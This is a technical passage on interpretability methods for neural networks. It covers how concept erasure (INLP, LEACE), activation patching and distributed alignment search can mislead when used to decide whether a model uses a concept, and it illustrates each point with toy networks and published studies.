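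The version of network 2 that stores tense three times as strongly in mismatched sentences is an example. It outputs D, whether the sentence contains a date, and its largest-margin probe for tense has equal weights on the tense and date entries. Projection changes the activation of a past-tense sentence with a date from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and that of a past-tense sentence without a date from (3, −1) to (2, −2). The network's output is now 0 for all 900 matched sentences, so a researcher would see a large effect from removing tense, even though the network never uses it. A second round of INLP sets the output for the other 100 sentences to 0 as well.

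Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this on classifiers whose training gave them no reason to use the concept. One was a contradiction classifier that, like the one in the last section, was trained on data with no variation in negation. After INLP removed information about negation, this classifier ended up performing at chance, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the removal data. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded from the drop that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping the removal early didn't reliably help. In an artificial task where the classifier had to detect number words and the removed concept was sentence length, the classifier was more sensitive to length partway through removal than at the start.

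Neither control is well suited to catching this error. A random direction in 768 dimensions contains on average only 1/768 of a feature's squared length, so random removal will usually leave intact a correlated feature that targeted removal destroys. The control that restores the labels can also fail, as it does when the researcher uses LEACE on the original three networks.

In the original data, the date entry averages 0.8 for past-tense sentences and −0.8 for present-tense ones. To make these averages equal in network 2, LEACE sets the tense entry to 0 and replaces D with D − 0.8C. The output then shrinks from 1 to 0.2 in 90% of sentences. If the researcher restores the tense labels and retrains the output layer, the layer can add 0.8C back and recover D exactly. This control suggests that tense alone explains the damage. LEACE did remove only tense information, but the network ignores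 tense.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | D | D | C |
| Output after LEACE, fitted on the original data | 0 | D − 0.8C | 0 |
| Output after LEACE, fitted on decorrelated data | D | D | 0 |

Fitting LEACE on data in which tense and date are uncorrelated solves the problem here. The date entry then has the same average for both tenses, so LEACE does not change it, and only the network that uses tense changes its output.

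A proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, implies that on the original data LEACE must either destroy the linear information about dates or leave tense readable among sentences of the same kind, dated or undated. The paper is about keeping sensitive facts out of shared medical data, but the mathematics applies equally to tense and dates. Suppose a method hid tense from linear probes in the whole dataset, and also separately among dated sentences and among undated ones. The average past-tense activation would then be a mixture of 90% of the average for dated sentences and 10% of the average for undated ones. For present-tense sentences, the proportions would be reversed. Hiding tense in the whole dataset requires the two mixtures to be equal, which is possible only if dated and undated sentences have the same average, and then linear probes can't detect dates either.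 In network 2, LEACE leaves tense readable. Among dated sentences, the remaining number is 0.2 for the past tense and 1.8 for the present.

One alternative to LEACE equalises the averages only within each group. In a test on chest X-rays, it removed information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which often accompanies the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. It avoided most of the loss that LEACE caused in linear predictions of the diagnosis. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, which tends to help most when the task and the concept are highly correlated. Both methods need labels for the feature they protect.

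### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Barez and colleagues point out in their survey that removing a concept can leave some information about it behind or affect other concepts. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues measure both failures with *validation probes*, which they train on separate data where the target concept and another property are uncorrelated.

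*Completeness* is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target. For removal, the ideal is that the validation probe gives each of the k labels the same probability. If δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's actual probabilities and these equal ones, then

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ

With two labels, a probe that still gives "past" 0.8 and "present" 0.2 has δ = 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. *Selectivity* is how little the intervention changes predictions of the other property. It equals 1 − δ/m, where δ now compares the probabilities before and after the intervention, and m is the largest change possible. If a date probe's probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, then δ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.78. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is about 0.53 here.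 An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but usually low completeness, and the harmonic mean then gives it a low reliability.

Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT's last layer in a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects. The target was the subject's number (singular or plural), and the other property was the number of a distracting noun just before the verb. RLACE, in the table, is another linear removal method. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation towards the opposite value instead of deleting the concept.

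| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

These figures make removal look much worse than setting the opposite value, but its low completeness has more than one possible cause. INLP may have left information behind, or the validation probe may be erratic on activations that no sentence produces, as Canby and colleagues suggest. Swapping "boy" for "boys" makes a subject plural, but no English noun would make it neither singular nor plural. Completeness can also be low even when the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence, for example, completeness is only 0.2.

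More recent measurements cover larger models, but only for interventions that set a new value. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of agreement test. AlterRep's completeness was 0.95 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and almost 1 in the much smaller Pythia-70M, but its selectivity was only 0.65 and 0.32. The paper's own method had a reliability of 0.87 and 0.89. That method changes the activation in whatever direction most raises the score of, say, "are" relative to "is", so the output is bound to change, and high reliability doesn't show that the model was using grammatical number. Selectivity scores also cover only the properties that the researchers chose to check, and these agreement tests checked only one.

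### When removal changes nothing

If accuracy stays high after removal, the network may still be using the concept in a form that the method didn't delete. After LEACE, the date entry of network 2 takes the values 0.2, −0.2, 1.8 and −1.8. Each corresponds to a different combination of tense and date, so a non-linear probe or a later layer could recover tense perfectly. Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers only the loss that training minimises, not accuracy. The rule "past if the number is positive" is still right 90% of the time here, but training wouldn't select it because its rare errors are so large.

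How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove grammatical information from models trained for translation and semantic parsing, and judged the remaining non-linear traces to be negligible, partly because a probe could then label every word correctly in at most 9.7% of sentences. But this probe was linear, so it could not have detected non-linear traces. The effect of removing all the grammatical information on the models' own performance is better evidence, and suggests that most of the grammatical information they used was in linear form.

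Methods for non-linear removal exist, but they are difficult to test because a different probe may find what the first one missed. In one test from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a neural-network probe recovered the removed concept with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour probe with 57.3%, against a baseline of 50.1%. Some methods are also unsuitable for experiments on the network itself. Obliviator, for example, can return a vector with a different number of dimensions, which the next layer can't accept (*MANCE*, 2026). Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can hide a concept from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

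The network may also have a second copy of the information. Suppose two entries are each 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for present-tense ones, and the output is the larger of the two. Setting only one entry to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to 0 changes it for every past-tense sentence. Testing one entry at a time would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use tense.

Later layers can also recover information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. When they removed it from a higher layer, the gap was 17 to 46 points. The early layers still carried the identity of each word, and later layers could presumably recover much of the part-of-speech information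 from that.

To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues use *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each step to activations altered by the earlier steps. Removing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised the loss to 3.24, which they attribute to damage to other features. LEACE may also cause such damage. In Pythia-6.9B it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by ignoring context and predicting from token frequency alone. A model that does worse than this baseline is probably malfunctioning on unfamiliar activations as well as missing part of speech.

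The network may also compensate for a deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another made up for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. Both studies disabled components rather than removing concepts, so they show that a small drop in performance can be misleading, but not how often this happens with concept removal.

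Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the network to react to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 gives the signal for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of many later components closely followed a straight line:

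contribution = a + γλ

Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Components with a negative slope oppose the main signal even without an intervention, and they oppose it less when it weakens.

Suppose the main neurons add 10λ to the score of the correct answer and a later component adds −4λ, where λ is the strength of the signal and is normally 1. The normal score is 6, and removing the signal lowers it to 0. This drop of 6 correctly measures the net effect on the answer but understates the main neurons' direct contribution, which is 10. Reversing the signal instead of removing it takes the score to −6, which doubles the change and makes a weak effect easier to detect.

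## Activation patching

Removing a concept from an activation may leave a state that no ordinary sentence produces. Activation patching instead copies in a value from a second input, so the researcher can choose what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The model's activations carry information about the landmark, the language and the kind of word that should come next, and a deletion could disturb any of these. Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language. Inserting activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language instead.

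### The procedure and its score

A patching experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a donor and a recipient that differ in the property of interest and lead to different outputs.
2. Run the model on the donor and store its activation at one site, such as layer 12 at the last token.
3. Run the model on the recipient, overwrite the activation at the same site with the stored one, and let the later layers continue.
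4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the donor's.

The researcher then repeats this for other sites and other pairs of prompts.

The usual measure is the difference between two *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For example, if the donor prompt is "She drove to the coast and" and the recipient prompt is "She drives to the coast and", the measure could be the logit of "swam" minus the logit of "swims".

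| Run | Logit difference | Probability of "swam", if "swims" is the only alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unpatched | −2 | 12% |
| Recipient, patched | 1 | 73% |
| Donor | 3 | 95% |

To compare sites and prompts, researchers normalise the result. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use a ratio of this form:

(patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

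A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the donor's output in full. In the example, the score is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

The same ratio calculated from the probabilities is about 0.73. If the researcher checks only whether the model's preferred word has changed, the patch counts as a complete success. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that such choices can lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences. A component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed.

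Logit differences can also mislead. A patch that breaks the model might make "swam" and "swims" equally likely, which moves the difference from −2 to 0 and gives a score of 0.4. Checking each logit separately or running a control patch from an unrelated sentence can reveal this.

Step 4 has to measure the model's output, not the probe's score. Adding α times the probe's weight vector w to an activation raises the probe's score by α(w·w), whatever the later layers do. In the small network whose output does not depend on its tense entry, changing that entry from −1 to +1 switches the probe's prediction from "present" to "past" but does not change the output.

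Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, edited a model's activations and measured the effect on a probe. They trained probes to recognise relations between words, such as synonymy ("happy" and "joyful") and hypernymy ("dog" and "animal"). They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, to break the activations into features. They then deleted the features with the largest weights in the probe, or inserted them into activations from unrelated word pairs. They call a feature "necessary" if deleting it lowers the probe's preference for the relation, and "sufficient" if inserting it raises that preference. They state that they make no causal claim about the tokens the model predicts. This is the right limit, especially since they chose the features for their influence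 on the probe. They found that hypernymy is easy to strengthen but hard to suppress, which describes how the evidence available to a probe is spread across features but doesn't show whether the model uses hypernymy.

### Restoring a behaviour and disrupting it

Swapping the donor and the recipient gives a different experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising. Suppose a researcher is studying why a model produces the past-tense verb "swam". In denoising, the researcher inserts the past-tense activation into the present-tense run to test whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher inserts the present-tense activation into the past-tense run to test whether the original activation was *necessary* to maintain the behaviour.

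Let x be the present-tense prompt and x* the past-tense one. M(x) is the activation at the site when the model reads x, and Y(x, m) is the logit difference when the model reads x with the site set to m. The two effects are

restoring = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x, M(x))

disrupting = Y(x*, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x))

In causal mediation analysis, both are *indirect effects*, meaning the part of the effect of changing the prompt that passes through this site. The rest of the network is processing a different prompt in each case, so the two effects can have very different sizes. In the example, the restoring effect is 3 out of a total effect of 5. If the past-tense run still had a logit difference of 2.5 after the reverse patch, the disrupting effect would be only 0.5.

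Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two simple circuits. Suppose components A and B both equal 1 on the past-tense prompt and 0 on the present-tense one.

| Circuit | Output after restoring A alone | Output after disrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output is 1 only if A and B are both 1 | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Output is 1 if either A or B is 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |

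Only disruption reveals that A matters in the first circuit, and only restoration reveals it in the second. Restoration is also the only one that works when later layers compensate for a disruption, as described in the last section. *PatchLens* (2026), a set of interpretability tools for non-experts, advises that if a restoring patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The first circuit is a counterexample, because A carries relevant information but restoring it alone doesn't change the output.

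Both effects are averages over the chosen pairs of prompts. A site might be necessary for producing the past tense after "She drove to the coast and" but not in a passage full of other past-tense verbs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using pairs with small differences to explore a network, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a hypothesis about it.

Patching sites one at a time can also miss how they interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analyse this problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose sites A and B normally have the values a = 0 and b = 0, and B copies A's value unless B is patched. One hypothesis is that the output is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a). Patching A to 1 also changes B to 1, so both hypotheses predict an output of 2. Patching only B to 1 gives an output of 1 under both. Setting A to 1 and B to 3 distinguishes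 them, because the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 6. Patching A to 1 while holding B at 0 also distinguishes them, with predictions of 1 and 0. Holding B fixed measures the effect of A that doesn't pass through B, whereas letting B respond measures A's total effect.

Kadu and colleagues proved that when the connections between sites are linear, as here, patching two sites one at a time can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions in the space of cubic hypotheses. With five sites, the figure is 71.4%. In trained models, they found that patching one site at a time gave weak evidence rather than none. For the interaction they predicted from each connection, patching both sites together gave a mean squared signal more than ten times as large in 171 of 185 runs.

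Kadu and colleagues also tested a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave the milk to" with "Mary". Its main components are attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. They measured one head's effect on the answer, then altered an earlier head and measured the first head's effect again. In the median run, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that an effect measured at one site sometimes stays nearly the same when another site changes.

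### Probing and patching the same rhymes

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probing and patching to study whether language models plan rhymes. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. A model might choose a rhyme such as "night" only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it might prepare the rhyme at the line break.

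The probing experiment used 1,200 couplets written by another language model, with the second lines removed. The models under study then wrote new second lines. Linear probes, trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on the other 200, predicted the final rhyme word from a single activation. That word came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, similar probes did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies.

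Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the next token position. If a model prepares the rhyme at the line break, probes there should be more accurate. They report the gap in accuracy at the layer where it is largest, which makes the reported gaps somewhat too large. In the Gemma-3 family, the gap grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the model with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap's 95% confidence interval included zero, but the gap was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family. Probes at the line break detected information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of all three families.

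For the patching experiment, they used five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activation at the line break or at the last word of the first line, one layer at a time. They then sampled 20 completions for each pair and counted how many rhymed with the donor's word instead of the recipient's. After one successful patch at the last word, a line that began "and hoped that" ended with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". They also tried patching all layers at once. The table gives the share of completions that rhymed with the donor's word, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

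| Model | Line break, best single layer | Line break, all layers | Last word, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 (0.48–0.78) | 0.67 (0.57–0.75) | 0.85 (0.77–0.91) |
| Qwen3-32B | Near 0 | 0.01 (0.00–0.05) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Near 0 | 0.02 (0.01–0.07) | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same layer and peaked at 0.63 at layer 33. The model apparently copies information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then relies on the copy. Five attention heads do most of this copying. When Ma and Rui patched only the route from the last word through these heads to the line break, 57% of completions took the donor's rhyme.

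The other two models showed no sign of using the information at the line break, although probes could detect it there. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend to the rhyme word and so pick up information that the model never uses later. A researcher with only the probe results might have concluded that all three models plan their rhymes at the line break.

The sample is only five pairs, and at layer 33 the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, so the interval around 0.63 is wide. The intervals for patching all layers are probably too narrow, because they treat 100 completions from five pairs as independent. But the difference between 0.67 and 0.02 is far too large for these problems to explain, and a steering experiment with many more prompts gave the same pattern. Damage to the activations doesn't explain the results either. At the last word, inserting zeros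 or an activation from a sentence about the weather produced almost no donor rhymes in the two models tested, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B.

The negative results for Qwen and Llama are less conclusive than the positive one for Gemma. When Ma and Rui patched the line break, later positions could still attend to the original rhyme word. A model that switches rhymes only when both sources change, or that gives the rhyme word more weight, could have kept the original rhyme even if it also used the line break. Patching the last word while holding the line break at its original activations would test this. If fewer completions then took the donor's rhyme, the line break would matter.

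Patching only one layer is a common source of false negatives, and patching all layers removes it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, patched only the layer where its probe worked best. It lists this as a limitation, since patching several layers might have had an effect in a model where the single-layer patch failed.

### From a site to a concept

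Ma and Rui found a site in Gemma that matters for rhyme, but they replaced all 5,376 numbers in the activation there, so their patch doesn't show which part of the activation carries the rhyme. In the extreme case, a researcher replaces the last layer's activation at the final position. The model then gives exactly the donor's next-token probabilities, because it computes them from that activation alone, and the normalised score is 1 whatever the difference between the prompts.

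Matched donors, described earlier with the three networks, narrow down what the patch changes. The other approach is to patch only part of the activation. If v is a direction of length 1, h_r the recipient's activation and h_d the donor's, the patched activation is

h_r + (v·h_d − v·h_r)v

This replaces the recipient's value along v with the donor's and leaves its values along all perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, patching from (1, 5) into (−1, 2) along v = (1, 0) gives (1, 2). The same method works for a *subspace*, which is the set of all linear combinations of several directions.

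Wong and colleagues patched directions taken from probes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Immediately after the last option, a probe could already identify the correct one with high accuracy. But patching the directions this probe relied on had a negligible effect there, and the effect became large only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. The information was again decodable well before the point where changing it had an effect, though the models may have used it earlier along directions the probe didn't find.

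Patching a single direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. In one test, Wong and colleagues swapped the text of two options and patched the end of each option from the one with the same letter. In Llama, patching a single probe direction gave a normalised score of 0.747, while replacing the whole activation gave 0.178. They suggest that the whole activation also brought in content that didn't fit its new surroundings. In Qwen the order was reversed, with 0.380 for the single direction and 0.910 for the whole activation.

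### Learning the subspace

A researcher can also search for a subspace by its effect on the output, which requires a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two, S, and then adds the third. For the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If the researcher replaces S in the first calculation with its value from the second, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. They then make the same swap inside the network, where they think it stores S, and check whether the network outputs 14.

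This is an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It is a stricter standard than adding three numbers correctly, which a network could do without computing S.

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns where to make the swap. It rotates the activations into a new set of axes, replaces the recipient's first k coordinates with the donor's, and rotates back. In the training described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the patched network's outputs match those of the hypothetical algorithm as closely as possible. The researcher chooses k in the standard version, but a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns k.

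DAS learns from the network's outputs after the swap, so unlike a probe, it can distinguish between two networks that differ only in their last step.

Even when patching a subspace succeeds, the subspace may not represent the concept itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies another, but this subspace could be split into parts that represented the identities of the two words. The subspace for whether two items were equal did not break down into representations of the individual items.

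### Dormant pathways

Because DAS selects for an effect on the output, it may find a way to produce that effect that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x. Its activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The first entry varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The third carries x to the output.

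Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which is never active in normal use. The effect appears only when the patch mixes h₁ and h₂. Replacing both entries with the donor's values gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

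Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction that represents which name comes first. They ran one search on the activations inside layer 8's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, and another on the *residual stream*, the main activation that each layer reads and adds to. A matrix converts the MLP's 3,072 internal entries into 768 outputs, so the matrix's null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changes within that space don't affect the rest of the model.

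| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one direction inside it nearly halved the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual stream direction was genuine.

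Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that real representations usually extend into the null space of later computations, because inputs cause variation there too. They apply the null-space test to h₃ in the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Its part outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject h₃.

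This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it weakens it. However, the illusory direction also gives 5. With a single output, everything outside the null space lies along one line, so the rescaled test can't distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one. Wu and colleagues are right that the test isn't reliable in general, although their calculation doesn't show it.

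They also object that changing 4.2% of answers shows a failure to find anything rather than an illusion. In their own experiments, DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes when a model is almost undecided. That is true, but GPT-2's average logit difference here was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A fall of 46.7% would make it about 6.5 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because several components usually contribute to one answer.

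In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues also object that any direction that makes the model give one particular answer scores well under this procedure. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on new ones. This is a clear improvement, but it wouldn't rule out a dormant pathway, since the diagonal patch in the copying network works for every pair of inputs.

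The two sides agree about the residual stream. On the MLP, the comparison with patching the whole activation supports Makelov and colleagues. If the MLP carried the order of the names to later layers in the ordinary way, replacing its entire activation should have moved the answer in the expected direction. A patch that activates a normally inactive pathway changes more than the concept, so it doesn't show that the model uses the concept in the sense this report adopts.

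### Alignments that the search creates

Networks may store some concepts in non-linear forms that a rotation can't isolate. A more flexible map might isolate them, but its success is less informative, because the map itself may perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Intuitively, if every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from its activation and make the swap produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

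The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this isn't enough. They consider the clearly false hypothesis that a singular subject's gender determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". Suppose an activation has one entry for gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another for number, which makes the model output "are" when positive. Both words are singular, so the number entry is −0.5 for each. Patching from "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between the two entries changes (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model now outputs "are". The two inputs differ only in gender, but the patch also raises the number entry, which changes the verb. The model itself never connects the two entries.

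The model regularly uses the number entry, unlike the second entry of the copying network. If the number entry were −1.5, this patch would leave it at −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A rotation can't raise it further, because it has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. If it reads only the gender entry and writes equally to both entries, it changes (−1, −1.5) to (1, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural.

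Sutter and colleagues found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, and it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible hypothesis, that the model adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. Given 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and a donor that doesn't, such as 18 + 11, a successful swap makes the model answer 81 instead of 91. The map achieved this, but several results suggest that the model doesn't use the map's two directions this way. Deleting them lowered its accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although later layers could have compensated for some of the loss. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. And the same kind of map could use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition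 would do.

High interchange intervention accuracy shows that changing the subspace controls the output in the predicted way. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes it to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, but the cases above show that this is too strong. We need separate evidence to tell whether the network itself connects the subspace to the output in that way, such as the effect of deleting the subspace, or a failed attempt to fit a deliberately absurd hypothesis with the same kind of map.

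Patching may also create states that the network never produces in normal use. Even when a researcher replaces a whole activation, the network combines the donor's activation at one site with the recipient's everywhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda think that patches from real prompts usually disturb a model less than deletions do, and a researcher can check whether patched activations fall within the normal range. This check would detect a change to the copying network's dormant entry, which is otherwise always 0. It might miss the problem in the verb example, because an activation that leads to "are" is ordinary after a plural subject. Sutter and colleagues observe that a model may often reach the patched state, but from different inputs.

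## Whether the probe's direction is the one the model reads

A linear probe's weight vector gives the direction that best predicts a concept, which can differ from the direction along which the activations encode it. The network may read the activations along a third direction, so steering along the probe's weight vector may not test whether the model uses the concept.

### A perfect probe that steers nothing

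Suppose an activation has two entries,

h₁ = C + N

h₂ = N

where C is +1 for a past-tense sentence and −1 for a present-tense one, and N is an unrelated feature, such as how formal the sentence is. C and N are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The probe w = (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ = C, so it is always right. It gives h₂ as much weight as h₁, although h₂ alone contains no information about tense. The probe needs h₂ only to cancel the N in h₁.

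If a sentence changes from present to past and N stays the same, h₁ rises by 2 and h₂ doesn't change. The activations therefore encode tense along (1, 0). Suppose the next layer computes h₁ + h₂, which equals C + 2N. This network uses tense, since changing C from −1 to +1 raises its output by 2. But steering along the probe's direction turns the activation into (h₁ + α, h₂ − α), which leaves the sum unchanged for every α.

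If the output is r·h, adding a vector v to h changes the output by r·v. The vector r is the direction the network reads, here (1, 1). To find out whether the network uses tense, we need r·a, where a is the direction that carries tense. Steering along the probe's direction w measures r·w instead. These four networks, which have identical activations, show several ways the two values can differ.

| The network computes | Output | Uses tense? | Effect of adding the probe, (1, −1) | Effect of adding (1, 0) |
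|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | C | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ | C + 2N | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ + 2h₂ | C + 3N | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| h₂ | N | No | −1 | 0 |

Steering along the probe's direction gives the right answer for the first network, fails to detect that the second uses tense, and shifts the third's output in the wrong direction. It also changes the output of the fourth, which does not use tense.

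Deleting the probe's direction fails on the second network for the same reason. INLP's projection leaves C/2 + N in both entries, which still sum to C + 2N. LEACE does better because it reads tense along (1, −1) but subtracts it along (1, 0), leaving N in both entries and an output of 2N.

### From the probe's weights to the carrying direction

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in classifiers trained on brain recordings. In its simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so anyone who treats its weights as a map of the brain will wrongly place the signal at both sensors. The paper also describes a hypothetical surgeon who relies on such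 a map to decide where to cut.

A sensor with no signal can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two measurements, but the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. Its score correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone.

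They call the classifier's weights a filter and the carrying direction an activation pattern. For a single linear probe, the conversion is

a = Σw / Var(w·h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation's entries. In the tense example, h₁ has variance 2, h₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so

Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

and the probe's score has variance 1, so a is (1, 0) as well. A filter and its pattern are certain to agree only when the entries are uncorrelated and equally variable.

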